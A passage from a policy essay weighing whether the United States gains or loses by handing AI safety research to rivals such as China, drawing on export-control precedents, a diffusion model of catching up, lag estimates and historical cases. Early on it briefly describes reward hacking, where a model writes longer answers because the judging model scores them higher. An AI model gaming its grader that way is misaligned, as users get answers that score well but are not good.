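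Less of an AI laboratory's knowledge may be tacit than a laser laboratory's, because code describes a procedure exactly and anyone can copy it perfectly. But running the code is only part of post-training. A model can learn to earn high rewards without giving good answers, for example by writing longer ones if the judging model scores them higher. DeepSeek's report describes one precaution, which is to train the judging model on the reasons for a score as well as the score. It is harder to write down how an engineer notices the problem from a few odd answers, or decides whether to fix the data or start again.

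Shevlane and Dafoe use "sufficiency" to mean how much of what a user needs is in the publication itself. A paper on refusals would have high sufficiency for a laboratory that had already trained several models, but low sufficiency for a government institute that had never trained one.

China already gets some help from experienced researchers without a government deciding to provide it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country since 2017, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-authors. Co-authors also share knowledge that doesn't appear in their papers, and researchers who change employers take their know-how with them. However, university co-authors may never have worked on the post-training of a frontier model.

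A technique may be published even though the practical help needed to apply it is not available from open sources. Such help is also harder to confine to safety. A paper on training models to refuse requests covers only that subject, but an engineer who spends a month helping a rival laboratory do it may also notice that its data contain many duplicates or that its judging model is too weak. Fixing either problem would improve much else that the laboratory trains. Direct help therefore saves the recipient the most time, and it is also the kind of handover for which the sender has the least reason to claim that the recipient had it anyway.

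### What leading laboratories publish and withhold

The leading American laboratories published a good deal of their safety work in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how to train filters that block dangerous requests and answers, using examples that a model generates from written rules. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models by holding simulated conversations with them, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges content against a policy the user writes. In January 2026, Anthropic released into the public domain a new version of the constitution it uses to train Claude.

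Laboratories have kept some of their work private. Anthropic did not release the filters it runs on Claude or the training data it makes with the help of Claude's constitution. Laboratories' safety reports on new models often give scores on tests about biological weapons without printing the questions. OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and has cited competitive advantage as one reason. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Giving a rival such a paper as soon as it was finished would bring the recipient's work forward by six months at most.

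Anthropic has published only an outline of its methods for detecting distillation, but it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the relevant authorities.

A recipient can thus learn how to build many kinds of safeguard, but usually not exactly how a particular American one works. This is convenient for the sender, because the private details are often the ones that would help somebody get past the safeguard, and so belong in k. A recipient that wants to protect its own models may not need those details. It would probably get more from the difficult cases the laboratories have collected and advice on using them. The laboratories publish much less of that than of their general methods.

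### The foreign availability test

The foreign availability test in American export control is the closest legal precedent for the counterfactual argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768* defines the test's conditions. A foreign item is of comparable quality if it meets the specification on the American control list and is similar to the controlled item in function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life, among other things. For a country such as China, the quantity available is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. An item that a country makes itself counts as available to that country.

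In these rules, "item" covers technology as well as goods and software, so the test could in principle apply to an unpublished safety technique. American export rules generally don't cover published information.

One decision under the test concerned plasma etching tools, which cut circuit patterns into chips. In July 2014 an association of equipment makers claimed that China already made comparable ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened an inquiry into tools for etching features of 65 nanometres or less with its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), which requested the names and models of Chinese equivalents from the public. Officials then visited a manufacturer in China and a chip factory there that was using a Chinese tool. The government announced in the Federal Register (2015) that China had tools of comparable quality in sufficient quantity and that the American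 control no longer served its purpose. It proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, take the tools off its list.

The officials could watch a Chinese tool at work in a factory. They would find it much harder to tell whether a Chinese laboratory could make a safety technique work, because that depends partly on what its engineers know. A published paper is more like a manufacturer's brochure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts as evidence of availability, though it warns that one piece of evidence is usually not enough to meet any of the criteria.

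The analogy also fails when a government wants to end the supply. The President can override a finding for six months, then for up to twelve more, while the United States negotiates with the source country to stop the supply. If the supply continues, the control must be lifted. Such negotiations make sense for machines, which wear out and need spare parts, but they would achieve nothing once thousands of people have downloaded a paper.

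One export-control rule would be well worth copying. A company that has been refused an export licence can argue that the item is already available from foreign suppliers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security will not let a country build up a sufficient quantity through a series of small approvals. Handovers of safety research could add up in the same way. A sender might give a briefing, then some code, then a visit from engineers, and each time conclude that it was adding little to what the recipient already had, even though part of that came from the earlier handovers. The sender should compare the whole series with a future in which it had given nothing.

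The Corson report of 1982 considered whether the US government should restrict university research that might help the Soviet Union. A US National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the physicist Dale Corson, recommended no restrictions unless a technology met four conditions. It had to be developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source of information about it, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

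Constitutional AI would now fail the last condition because anyone can read about it, and so would GRPO, which came from China. But the condition is about sources of information, so it applies mainly to ideas and recipes. The United States could still have most of the engineers who know how to make a model's refusals withstand a determined attacker, even if it had long since stopped being the only source of information on RLHF.

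Both the Corson criteria and the foreign availability test were meant to help a government identify restrictions that are not worth having. Handing over research needs a stronger justification than lifting a restriction, if only because it takes up engineers' time. The 2015 finding was a reason to let American companies sell etching tools to China, but not to send American engineers to help the Chinese manufacturer improve its own.

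## How far the recipient is from the frontier

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower, for instance through published papers, without a deliberate handover. How much a handover adds depends partly on how fast diffusion is and partly on how far behind the frontier the recipient is.

### A model of catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long rival powers could keep to an agreement to pause frontier AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If δ is 0.1, diffusion closes 0.1 a month when the gap is 1, but only 0.02 a month when the gap is 0.2, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader.

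Suppose that the leader halts. The follower then closes the gap at speed a + δG. The time it needs to cross any small slice of the gap is the width of the slice divided by its speed at that point. Adding up the slices from G down to zero gives the catch-up time

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. The follower slows down as it gets closer, until it has only its own research to rely on. It therefore needs longer to catch a halted leader than its lag would suggest, the lag being the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now.

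If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both sides were moving at speed a + δG, so the lead in months was G / (a + δG). The lead and the catch-up time together therefore determine how much of the follower's progress came from diffusion. Gan takes a catch-up time of about 12 months and a lead of 4 to 8 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Lead before the halt | Catch-up time divided by lead | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress |
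|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 58% |

The share is highest in the top row because a follower that needs twelve months to make up a four-month lead must be very slow on its own.

These inputs are assumptions in a scenario, and Gan says that the diffusion share is derived from the model rather than measured directly. Measuring the lag would not be enough to determine this share, because a follower could stay six months behind for years whether it got most of its progress from diffusion or learned nothing from the leader and did equally fast research of its own. We would need to see what happened to the follower when the leader stopped, and no leading country has stopped for long enough to show this.

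### What a handover adds

The derivation that follows extends Gan's model to handovers and does not come from the paper. Suppose that a handover immediately closes g of the gap, and that both sides then continue their own research at constant speeds. Compare the gap in this future with the gap in the future without a handover. The leader's research widens both gaps equally and the follower's research narrows both equally, so neither affects the difference between them. Diffusion does affect it, because it does less for a recipient that is already closer. The difference shrinks at the rate δ, and after t months it is

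g × e^(−δt)

The recipient keeps everything it received, but it would have learned the same things a little later anyway. The formula expresses this counterfactual argument mathematically.

For the middle row of the table, setting the gap to 1, δ to 0.132 and a to 0.034 gives a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Half of the handover's effect on the gap is gone after about 5 months and four fifths after a year. The recipient's total benefit is the same as if the full effect had lasted for 1/δ, or about seven and a half months, and then stopped. That is a rough estimate of Mc, the months gained in capability use, for a technique the recipient would otherwise get by diffusion. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed lead. Mc would be about 4 with a lead of four months before the halt, and about 14 with a lead of eight months.

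The effects of some handovers would fade more slowly. A better way of running experiments, for instance, would increase the recipient's own research speed, a. If that speed rose by a tenth, the gap would eventually settle about 0.03 lower and stay there for as long as the recipient would otherwise have lacked the method. That is less than an immediate gain of 0.1, but it would be the larger effect after about twelve months.

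Better AI can also speed up research, so a handover's effect might grow instead of fading. In Gan's full model, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. But with the paper's values, until the leader reaches the end of the period, diffusion still shrinks the effect faster than the follower's own research can increase it. A follower with much more computing power could be an exception.

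The recipient's distance from the frontier matters most when the leader has halted. A handover that closes 0.1 of the gap saves the recipient about 0.6 months if the gap is 1, but about 1.9 months if the gap is 0.2. This is because diffusion moves the recipient forward more than twice as fast when the gap is wide, so it would soon have covered that distance without help. A leader that intends to pause therefore loses more, in months, by helping a rival that is close behind.

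### Limits at both ends

A handover to the closest rival may not always do the most harm, because g also depends on the recipient's position and may be zero for recipients nearest the frontier or furthest from it.

A recipient at parity may already have the technique, especially if the technique is old. If American laboratories have relied on it for two years to get their models to the present level, a rival six months behind almost certainly has it or an equivalent. If they started using it last month, the rival may well not have it. This reasoning applies only to the use of a technique to improve capabilities, because a model can become very good at programming without becoming any harder to misuse.

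A recipient far behind the frontier may be unable to use the technique at all. GRPO, a training method developed in China, compares a model's answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that earn more reward. If the model fails every time, all its answers earn the same reward, so the developer has nothing to reinforce. The developer would first need a better model or easier tasks.

Even strong Chinese models can run into this limit. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.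 The best models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Training Kimi K3 on these tasks with a reward only for that outcome would probably have taught it very little, but the test also gives credit for earlier steps, which a developer could reward.

Computing power is another constraint. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind catches up with a halted leader in 12 months, but would need only 4.4 months with the leader's computing power. A recipient short of chips may understand a technique but be unable to run it on a large model. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

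Gan's diffusion term is also least believable for a country far behind. If diffusion always closed the same share δ of the gap, a country with no AI industry would advance faster than one just behind the leader. But δ depends on whether the country has researchers who can use what they read. The country with the most to gain is therefore probably one that is behind but close enough to use the technique quickly, as China is.

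### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually estimate the lag by finding an earlier leading model that the follower's best model matches and counting the months between the two releases. Many compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This comparison is a reasonable guide to China's position because the best open models in recent comparisons are Chinese, and China's closed models do not seem far ahead of them. In data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was available only through an online service, scored 149.1.

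Those scores come from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The comparison covers 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and longer exercises in which a model has to attack a simulated network by itself. One of these exercises has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours.

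In a report released on 1 May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the American frontier. It compared the best Chinese and American models on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To rate them on one scale, it used a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, so a model gets a high rating by solving tasks that others fail. CAISI then estimated how long ago the best American models were at China's current level.

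GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. It was similar in hacking to an Anthropic model only four months older.

| Evaluator | Follower | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 |
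| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects combined | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

### Why the estimates differ

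The choice of tests has the largest effect on the estimated gap. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested that the model was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public. On three sets of school mathematics competition problems, which had become too easy to distinguish the two models, V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

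Developers can also tune their models to do well on public benchmarks. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Its data were imperfect, because some people who run private tests on Chinese models use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

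The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months rather than four.

The lag tends to be larger on longer tasks, as it was for GLM-5.2. AISI gives its simulated networks less weight, partly because it has only a few and partly because it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The longer exercises may still be more relevant to a sender that mainly fears what the rival's systems could do without supervision.

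The date of the comparison matters too, because models improve in jumps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of building web pages when it came out in July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that it was significantly below the frontier in hacking. It ranked third on a general intelligence index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag might grow to nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and to distil American models.

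All these estimates compare models that evaluators could test, but leading American laboratories sometimes hold back their best ones, so the true lag may be larger. A smaller error overstates the lag, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. Six to eight months seems a better working estimate for late 2026 than four, because the private tests and the longer tasks mostly support the higher figure. The lag on any particular safety technique could be very different.

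If the lag grows, as Tom's Hardware suggests it could, handovers would do more harm. In the example with a gap of 1, the lag would rise from six months to nine if δ fell by a third. Half of a handover's effect would then last about eight months instead of five.

### What a few months are worth

RAND objected that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The objection has some force, but withholding one technique from a rival for six months doesn't give the sender a six-month lead. The lead comes from everything the leader has and the follower lacks, including chips. If one technique accounts for a tenth of a six-month lead, handing it over shortens the lead by about 0.6 months at first and by less later. The sender would have to give away many techniques, or an unusually important one, to lose most of its lead.

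RAND is right that a month could become much more valuable. Gan models AI progress from systems that automate the engineering of other AI systems to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the capability scale and 3 for the second. By Gan's formula, a rival three months behind would trail by about 4% of the scale when the leader was three months in, but by half the scale when the leader finished. Near the end, even a 0.6-month gap would equal about a sixth of the scale.

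The timing of the handover therefore matters a lot. If it happened at the start of the 18 months, most of its effect would be gone by the last three, because the recipient would have learned the same things by diffusion. A handover just before the last three months would still have most of its effect when capability was rising fastest. A government that expected progress to accelerate could reasonably share a technique early and withhold a similar one later, but it might not recognise the acceleration until it was well under way.

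A lead also gives the leader room to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if American laboratories slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead, they will value every month of it highly and reject almost any handover, even one that would help China very little. A sender that can't say what it wants the lead for can't put a sensible value on c, the loss from a month of capability use.

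Under Gan's assumptions, a six-month lead allows a pause of about twelve months, because diffusion weakens as the follower catches up. A joint pause could last longer, but both sides would stop advancing, including by adopting each other's methods, so the gap would stay where an earlier handover left it.

Computing power would keep growing during the pause, though, so the longer the pause had lasted, the sooner a follower that broke the agreement would catch up. In Gan's main example, both countries can be willing to keep the agreement until month 18.9 (or month 25.5 if they also commit to matching safety research). By then the catch-up time has fallen to about 7 months and is falling by about a quarter of a month each month. A handover that shortened the catch-up time by half a month would therefore end the agreement about two months earlier. So the sender should be more careful about sharing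 dual-use techniques shortly before a joint pause than its ordinary estimate of Mc would suggest.

The value of a few months is easier to see in cybersecurity. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. With a lag of only four months, losing one month would be serious for an organisation that needs all four to update its systems. But many attacks don't require a frontier model, and being six months behind is no obstacle to them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

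If only finishing first matters, losing the lead temporarily may do little harm. In one of Gan's calculations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly keeps advancing and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. Giving the follower one technique would hardly change that result, but a programme that made its own research several times faster could.

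## Talent and what the recipient's own researchers would find

Skilled researchers are more likely to find a technique without help, which reduces the months gained from a handover. But they also get a technique working sooner once they are given it, which increases the months gained.

The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named the second ability absorptive capacity in 1990. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, understand it and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know about related subjects. A company's own research therefore produces discoveries and keeps the company able to understand other people's. A company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice an outside discovery that it badly needs.

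The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had put a similar idea into an equation in 1966. One of their examples was farming, where better educated farmers tended to adopt profitable new methods sooner. Let A be the level of technology a country uses, T the best level known anywhere, and h the education of its people. Then

dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

The follower country catches up at a speed equal to the gap multiplied by Φ(h), which rises with education. (Gan's diffusion term has the same form, with a fixed share δ in place of Φ(h).) If T grows at a constant rate λ, the follower eventually grows at that rate too, and the gap settles at a fraction λ/Φ(h) of the follower's own level, so doubling Φ(h) halves that fraction.

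The follower in this model progresses only by adopting what others know, so the equation describes absorptive capacity and leaves out independent discovery. It does show that absorptive capacity is not purely a reason to fear a handover, because a recipient that can quickly use the research it is given can do the same with published research.

As a small example that includes both effects, suppose a rival's best laboratory would need four months to discover a technique and two more to get it working. Any other recipient would take longer, by the same factor for both tasks. A handover saves the recipient the discovery time but not the time needed to get the technique working. The sender considers the effects over the next three years.

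| Speed of the recipient | Technique works without a handover | Technique works with a handover | Months gained within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the best laboratory | Month 6 | Month 2 | 4 |
| 3 times slower | Month 18 | Month 6 | 12 |
| 6 times slower | Month 36 | Month 12 | 24 |
| 12 times slower | Month 72 | Month 24 | 12 |
| 18 times slower | Month 108 | Month 36 | 0 |

Over three years, a recipient with mid-level research ability gains most from being given a technique. The best laboratory would have found it almost as soon on its own, and the slowest recipient spends all three years trying to make it work. With no time limit, the slowest recipient would gain most, because it would need the same time to get the technique running even if it had found the technique itself.

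Real recipients may be much better at either discovering the technique or getting it working. A recipient that needed 24 months to discover it but only two to get it working would save 24 months if it were handed over, and would have it working two months later. If the technique makes systems more capable, a sender should worry most about this kind of rival. Many Americans long thought of China this way, as quick to copy and slow to invent.

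### China's AI researchers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people named on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory. They started with 223 names and used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to find which institutions each person had listed on publications over the years.

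Of the 201 people with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Thirty-one of those 49 spent a single year in the United States, and only nine spent five years or more. Three of the nine still had an American affiliation.

The Hoover Institution (2026) has since extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, a slightly smaller share than the year before. The core group of 31 people who worked on every paper looks more international, since only ten of them had spent their whole recorded careers there.

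These figures are less exact than they look. The first study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors, and some such records probably belong to other people with the same names. Such errors would make the authors look more international than they are. But someone who took a degree abroad without publishing anything might not show up as having left China. Not everyone on the list was a researcher, either. Of the V3 report's 197 authors, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

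The main finding probably holds despite these problems. A laboratory close to the frontier drew most of its staff from people with no recorded training abroad, so a sender can't assume that Chinese laboratories would run out of ideas without American universities. But where researchers studied is only indirect evidence of what they could discover. Methods such as GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers developed and American laboratories then adopted, are better evidence.

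The study's finding about people who return to China is weaker. The Hoover Institution reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and presents this as an American failure to retain talent. But the sample is made up of people who wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou, who are very likely to live in China, so it leaves out almost everyone who went to the United States and stayed.

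Studies that start from a wider group have found a different pattern. MacroPolo, a think tank, examined researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those it counted as top-tier, 47% had taken their first degree in China but only 28% worked there, up from 11% in 2019. The Carnegie Endowment reported in late 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there. So China seems to be keeping more of the people it trains, while those who settled in the United States have mostly stayed.

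The Chinese government may want to keep more of its AI researchers at home. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits raise the baseline by keeping skilled people in Chinese laboratories, but they also lower it by cutting those people off from the conversations through which researchers pick up tacit knowledge. A sender would also have fewer chances to ask Chinese researchers what they can do.

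### Safety researchers are a separate group

DeepSeek's authors are evidence of general AI talent, but none of the job labels that Zegart and Johnston found in its papers is for safety. Some of the people labelled "research and engineering" or "compliance" may still have worked on it. A laboratory could have hundreds of excellent engineers but only a handful who have tried to make a model's refusals withstand a determined attacker.

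China has a growing number of AI safety researchers. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, counted about 26 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in the year to May 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In the spring of 2024 it had identified 11 key research groups. These counts give a rough idea of how many people could understand safety research handed to China. They are a much weaker guide to whether the companies that train the largest models use the work, because a university group can publish a good paper without any of those companies adopting its method.

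American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. On AI safety too, Americans' foreign co-authors come from China more often than from any other country, which suggests that Americans have long found Chinese colleagues worth working with on that subject. However, the data cover American papers, so they don't show how much safety work Chinese researchers do on their own. They also stop before 2023, because the later figures were incomplete, so they miss most of the research on the safety of today's language models.

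In the sender's calculation, general talent mostly determines Mc, the months gained in capability use, and safety talent mostly determines Ms, the months gained in safety use. Suppose a laboratory's many engineers would find the capability use of a technique in three months, while its two safety specialists would need eighteen months to find the safety use. If a handover got both working in two months, Mc would be 1 and Ms would be 16. The counterfactual argument favours a handover when Mc is small and Ms is large, as in this example.

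This argument could fail in two ways. First, a laboratory that decided to take safety seriously could transfer twenty engineers from other work and find the safety use much sooner. Second, Cohen and Levinthal's point about related knowledge also applies within a laboratory. If the two specialists are too few or too junior to use what they receive, the safety findings may go unread while their better-staffed colleagues pick out whatever is useful for capability.

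### When help does not help

A recipient with a weak talent base may gain nothing from a handover, or even lose time. Nuclear weapons programmes offer some well-documented cases. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology, such as weapon designs and the means to enrich uranium, at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that these transfers had limited success.

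Montgomery's main example is the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which many accounts blame for speeding up the spread of the bomb. Khan stole plans for a uranium centrifuge from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel company. Urenco had given up on the design, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine in favor of the stolen design. By an estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed the simpler kind themselves took two years on average.

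By that comparison, the stolen plans set Pakistan back four years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Pakistan's machine was harder to build than the others, which explains some of the delay. But Pakistan chose that design because it had the plans. A recipient with better engineers might have seen that they were not worth using.

Khan later supplied Iran and Libya, which had the same difficulties and less industry to help overcome them. North Korea did better. It chose a superior Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, but the centrifuges played no part in its first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

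Montgomery also points out that the states that seek help are often those least able to use it. This makes the record harder to interpret than he suggests, because if weak programmes are the most likely to ask for help, programmes that received it will do badly on average even where it did some good. We can conclude from the historical cases that help can fail, and that it probably did harm in Pakistan's case, but not how much a competent recipient would have gained from the same help.

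Missing know-how also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. According to *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* (Dennis, 2013), a weapons programme without it is likely to fail more often early on and to cost more, but will probably continue.

These cases are a poor guide to China's leading laboratories, which have already made American methods work without help. They are more relevant to a state with a small AI industry, where a sender may have little reason either to worry about capability spillover or to expect better safety. A badly chosen handover could even make Ms negative. For example, a ministry with three engineers might abandon a crude filter that blocks most dangerous requests, then spend two years failing to get an elaborate American replacement running. Simple techniques, and help choosing among them, would suit such a recipient better than the sender's best work.

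### How often people find the same thing

So far the argument has assumed that a capable rival would find a given technique in some number of months. Software security is one of the few fields where researchers have tried to measure how often people independently discover the same thing. A government that discovers a flaw in common software can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The rate of rediscovery matters because secrecy is riskier if others are likely to find the same flaw.

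Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often people independently find the same software flaw. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret, along with working attacks that used them. They estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws within a year, and that a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

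The studies' results differ largely because they covered different flaws. Herr and his colleagues used reports that people had sent to software makers, often for a reward, about popular products that many others were searching at the same time. RAND studied flaws that skilled attackers had thought worth keeping, which were probably harder to find. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed any flaw that a foreign intelligence service found and kept secret. Herr's data, by contrast, stop early, because a second person can no longer find a flaw once the maker has fixed it.

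Even the higher rate would weaken the counterfactual argument. If researchers rediscovered techniques as often as software flaws, a rival would fail to find at least four out of five within a year. The share it missed would be higher still, because both studies count discovery by anyone, while a sender cares about one recipient.

But independent rediscovery is probably more common for research ideas than for software flaws. A large program contains many flaws, and two people searching it may never look in the same place. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly work on the same few well-known problems, read the same papers and try the obvious next step at about the same time. A rival also doesn't need to find the same technique. If it wants to spend less on human raters, any method that reduces that spending will work.

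A rival can also learn that something is possible without learning how to do it. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model four months later. It is unclear how far DeepSeek had got before September, and American officials would say that distillation helped, but knowing that the approach worked must have been useful. If an American laboratory announces that it has made its models very hard to trick, Chinese researchers will likewise know that the problem is worth working on, even if they see no details.

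In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Lists like this show that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody has a matching list of discoveries that only one person made.

Some techniques are also much harder to rediscover than others. A researcher without access to a frontier model may never see the failure that prompted the technique, and one without enough chips can't run the experiments that would reveal it. A sender should therefore ask how its own researchers found a technique. If they tried the obvious approach and it worked, the rival is likely to find it too. If they found it by accident during an expensive training run, sharing it could save even a very talented recipient many months.

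### Estimating what a rival keeps secret

A rival may already have the technique and be hiding it. The sender then can't fully see the baseline and has to estimate it from intelligence. The best-known failure of such an estimate was over the first Soviet atomic bomb.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, had thought the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman had thought they would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The intelligence agencies were closer. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 a memorandum from the CIA's director to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible one.

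The Soviet bomb came nearly four years before the date the CIA thought most likely and about ten months before the earliest date it thought barely possible. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Steury describes this as the estimate's last appearance, but Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, found it again in a CIA paper of 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. The director later told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months, which is true only of the earliest date.

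The estimate got worse as the analysts learned more. The 1946 range came close to the true date, but they then moved towards 1953. Their main mistake, on Steury's account, was to trust pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium. But an informant at a chemical works in eastern Germany reported that it was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts concluded that the Soviets couldn't have that much uranium and kept their estimate.

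The CIA based its timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project. But the Soviets had captured German scientists, knew that a bomb would work, and had spies in the American project. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. Without the spies, their first test would therefore have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before the date the CIA thought most probable.

Errors of this size can reverse a decision about a handover. Suppose that in July 1948 a state was considering giving the Soviets help that would let them test a bomb in six months. The official estimate implied that this would bring the test forward by 54 months, but the true figure was about 8. If each month did the sender 5 units of harm, as in the earlier example, the sender would have estimated the harm at 270 when it was really about 40. If it expected a benefit of 100, it would have refused and missed a net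 gain of about 60.

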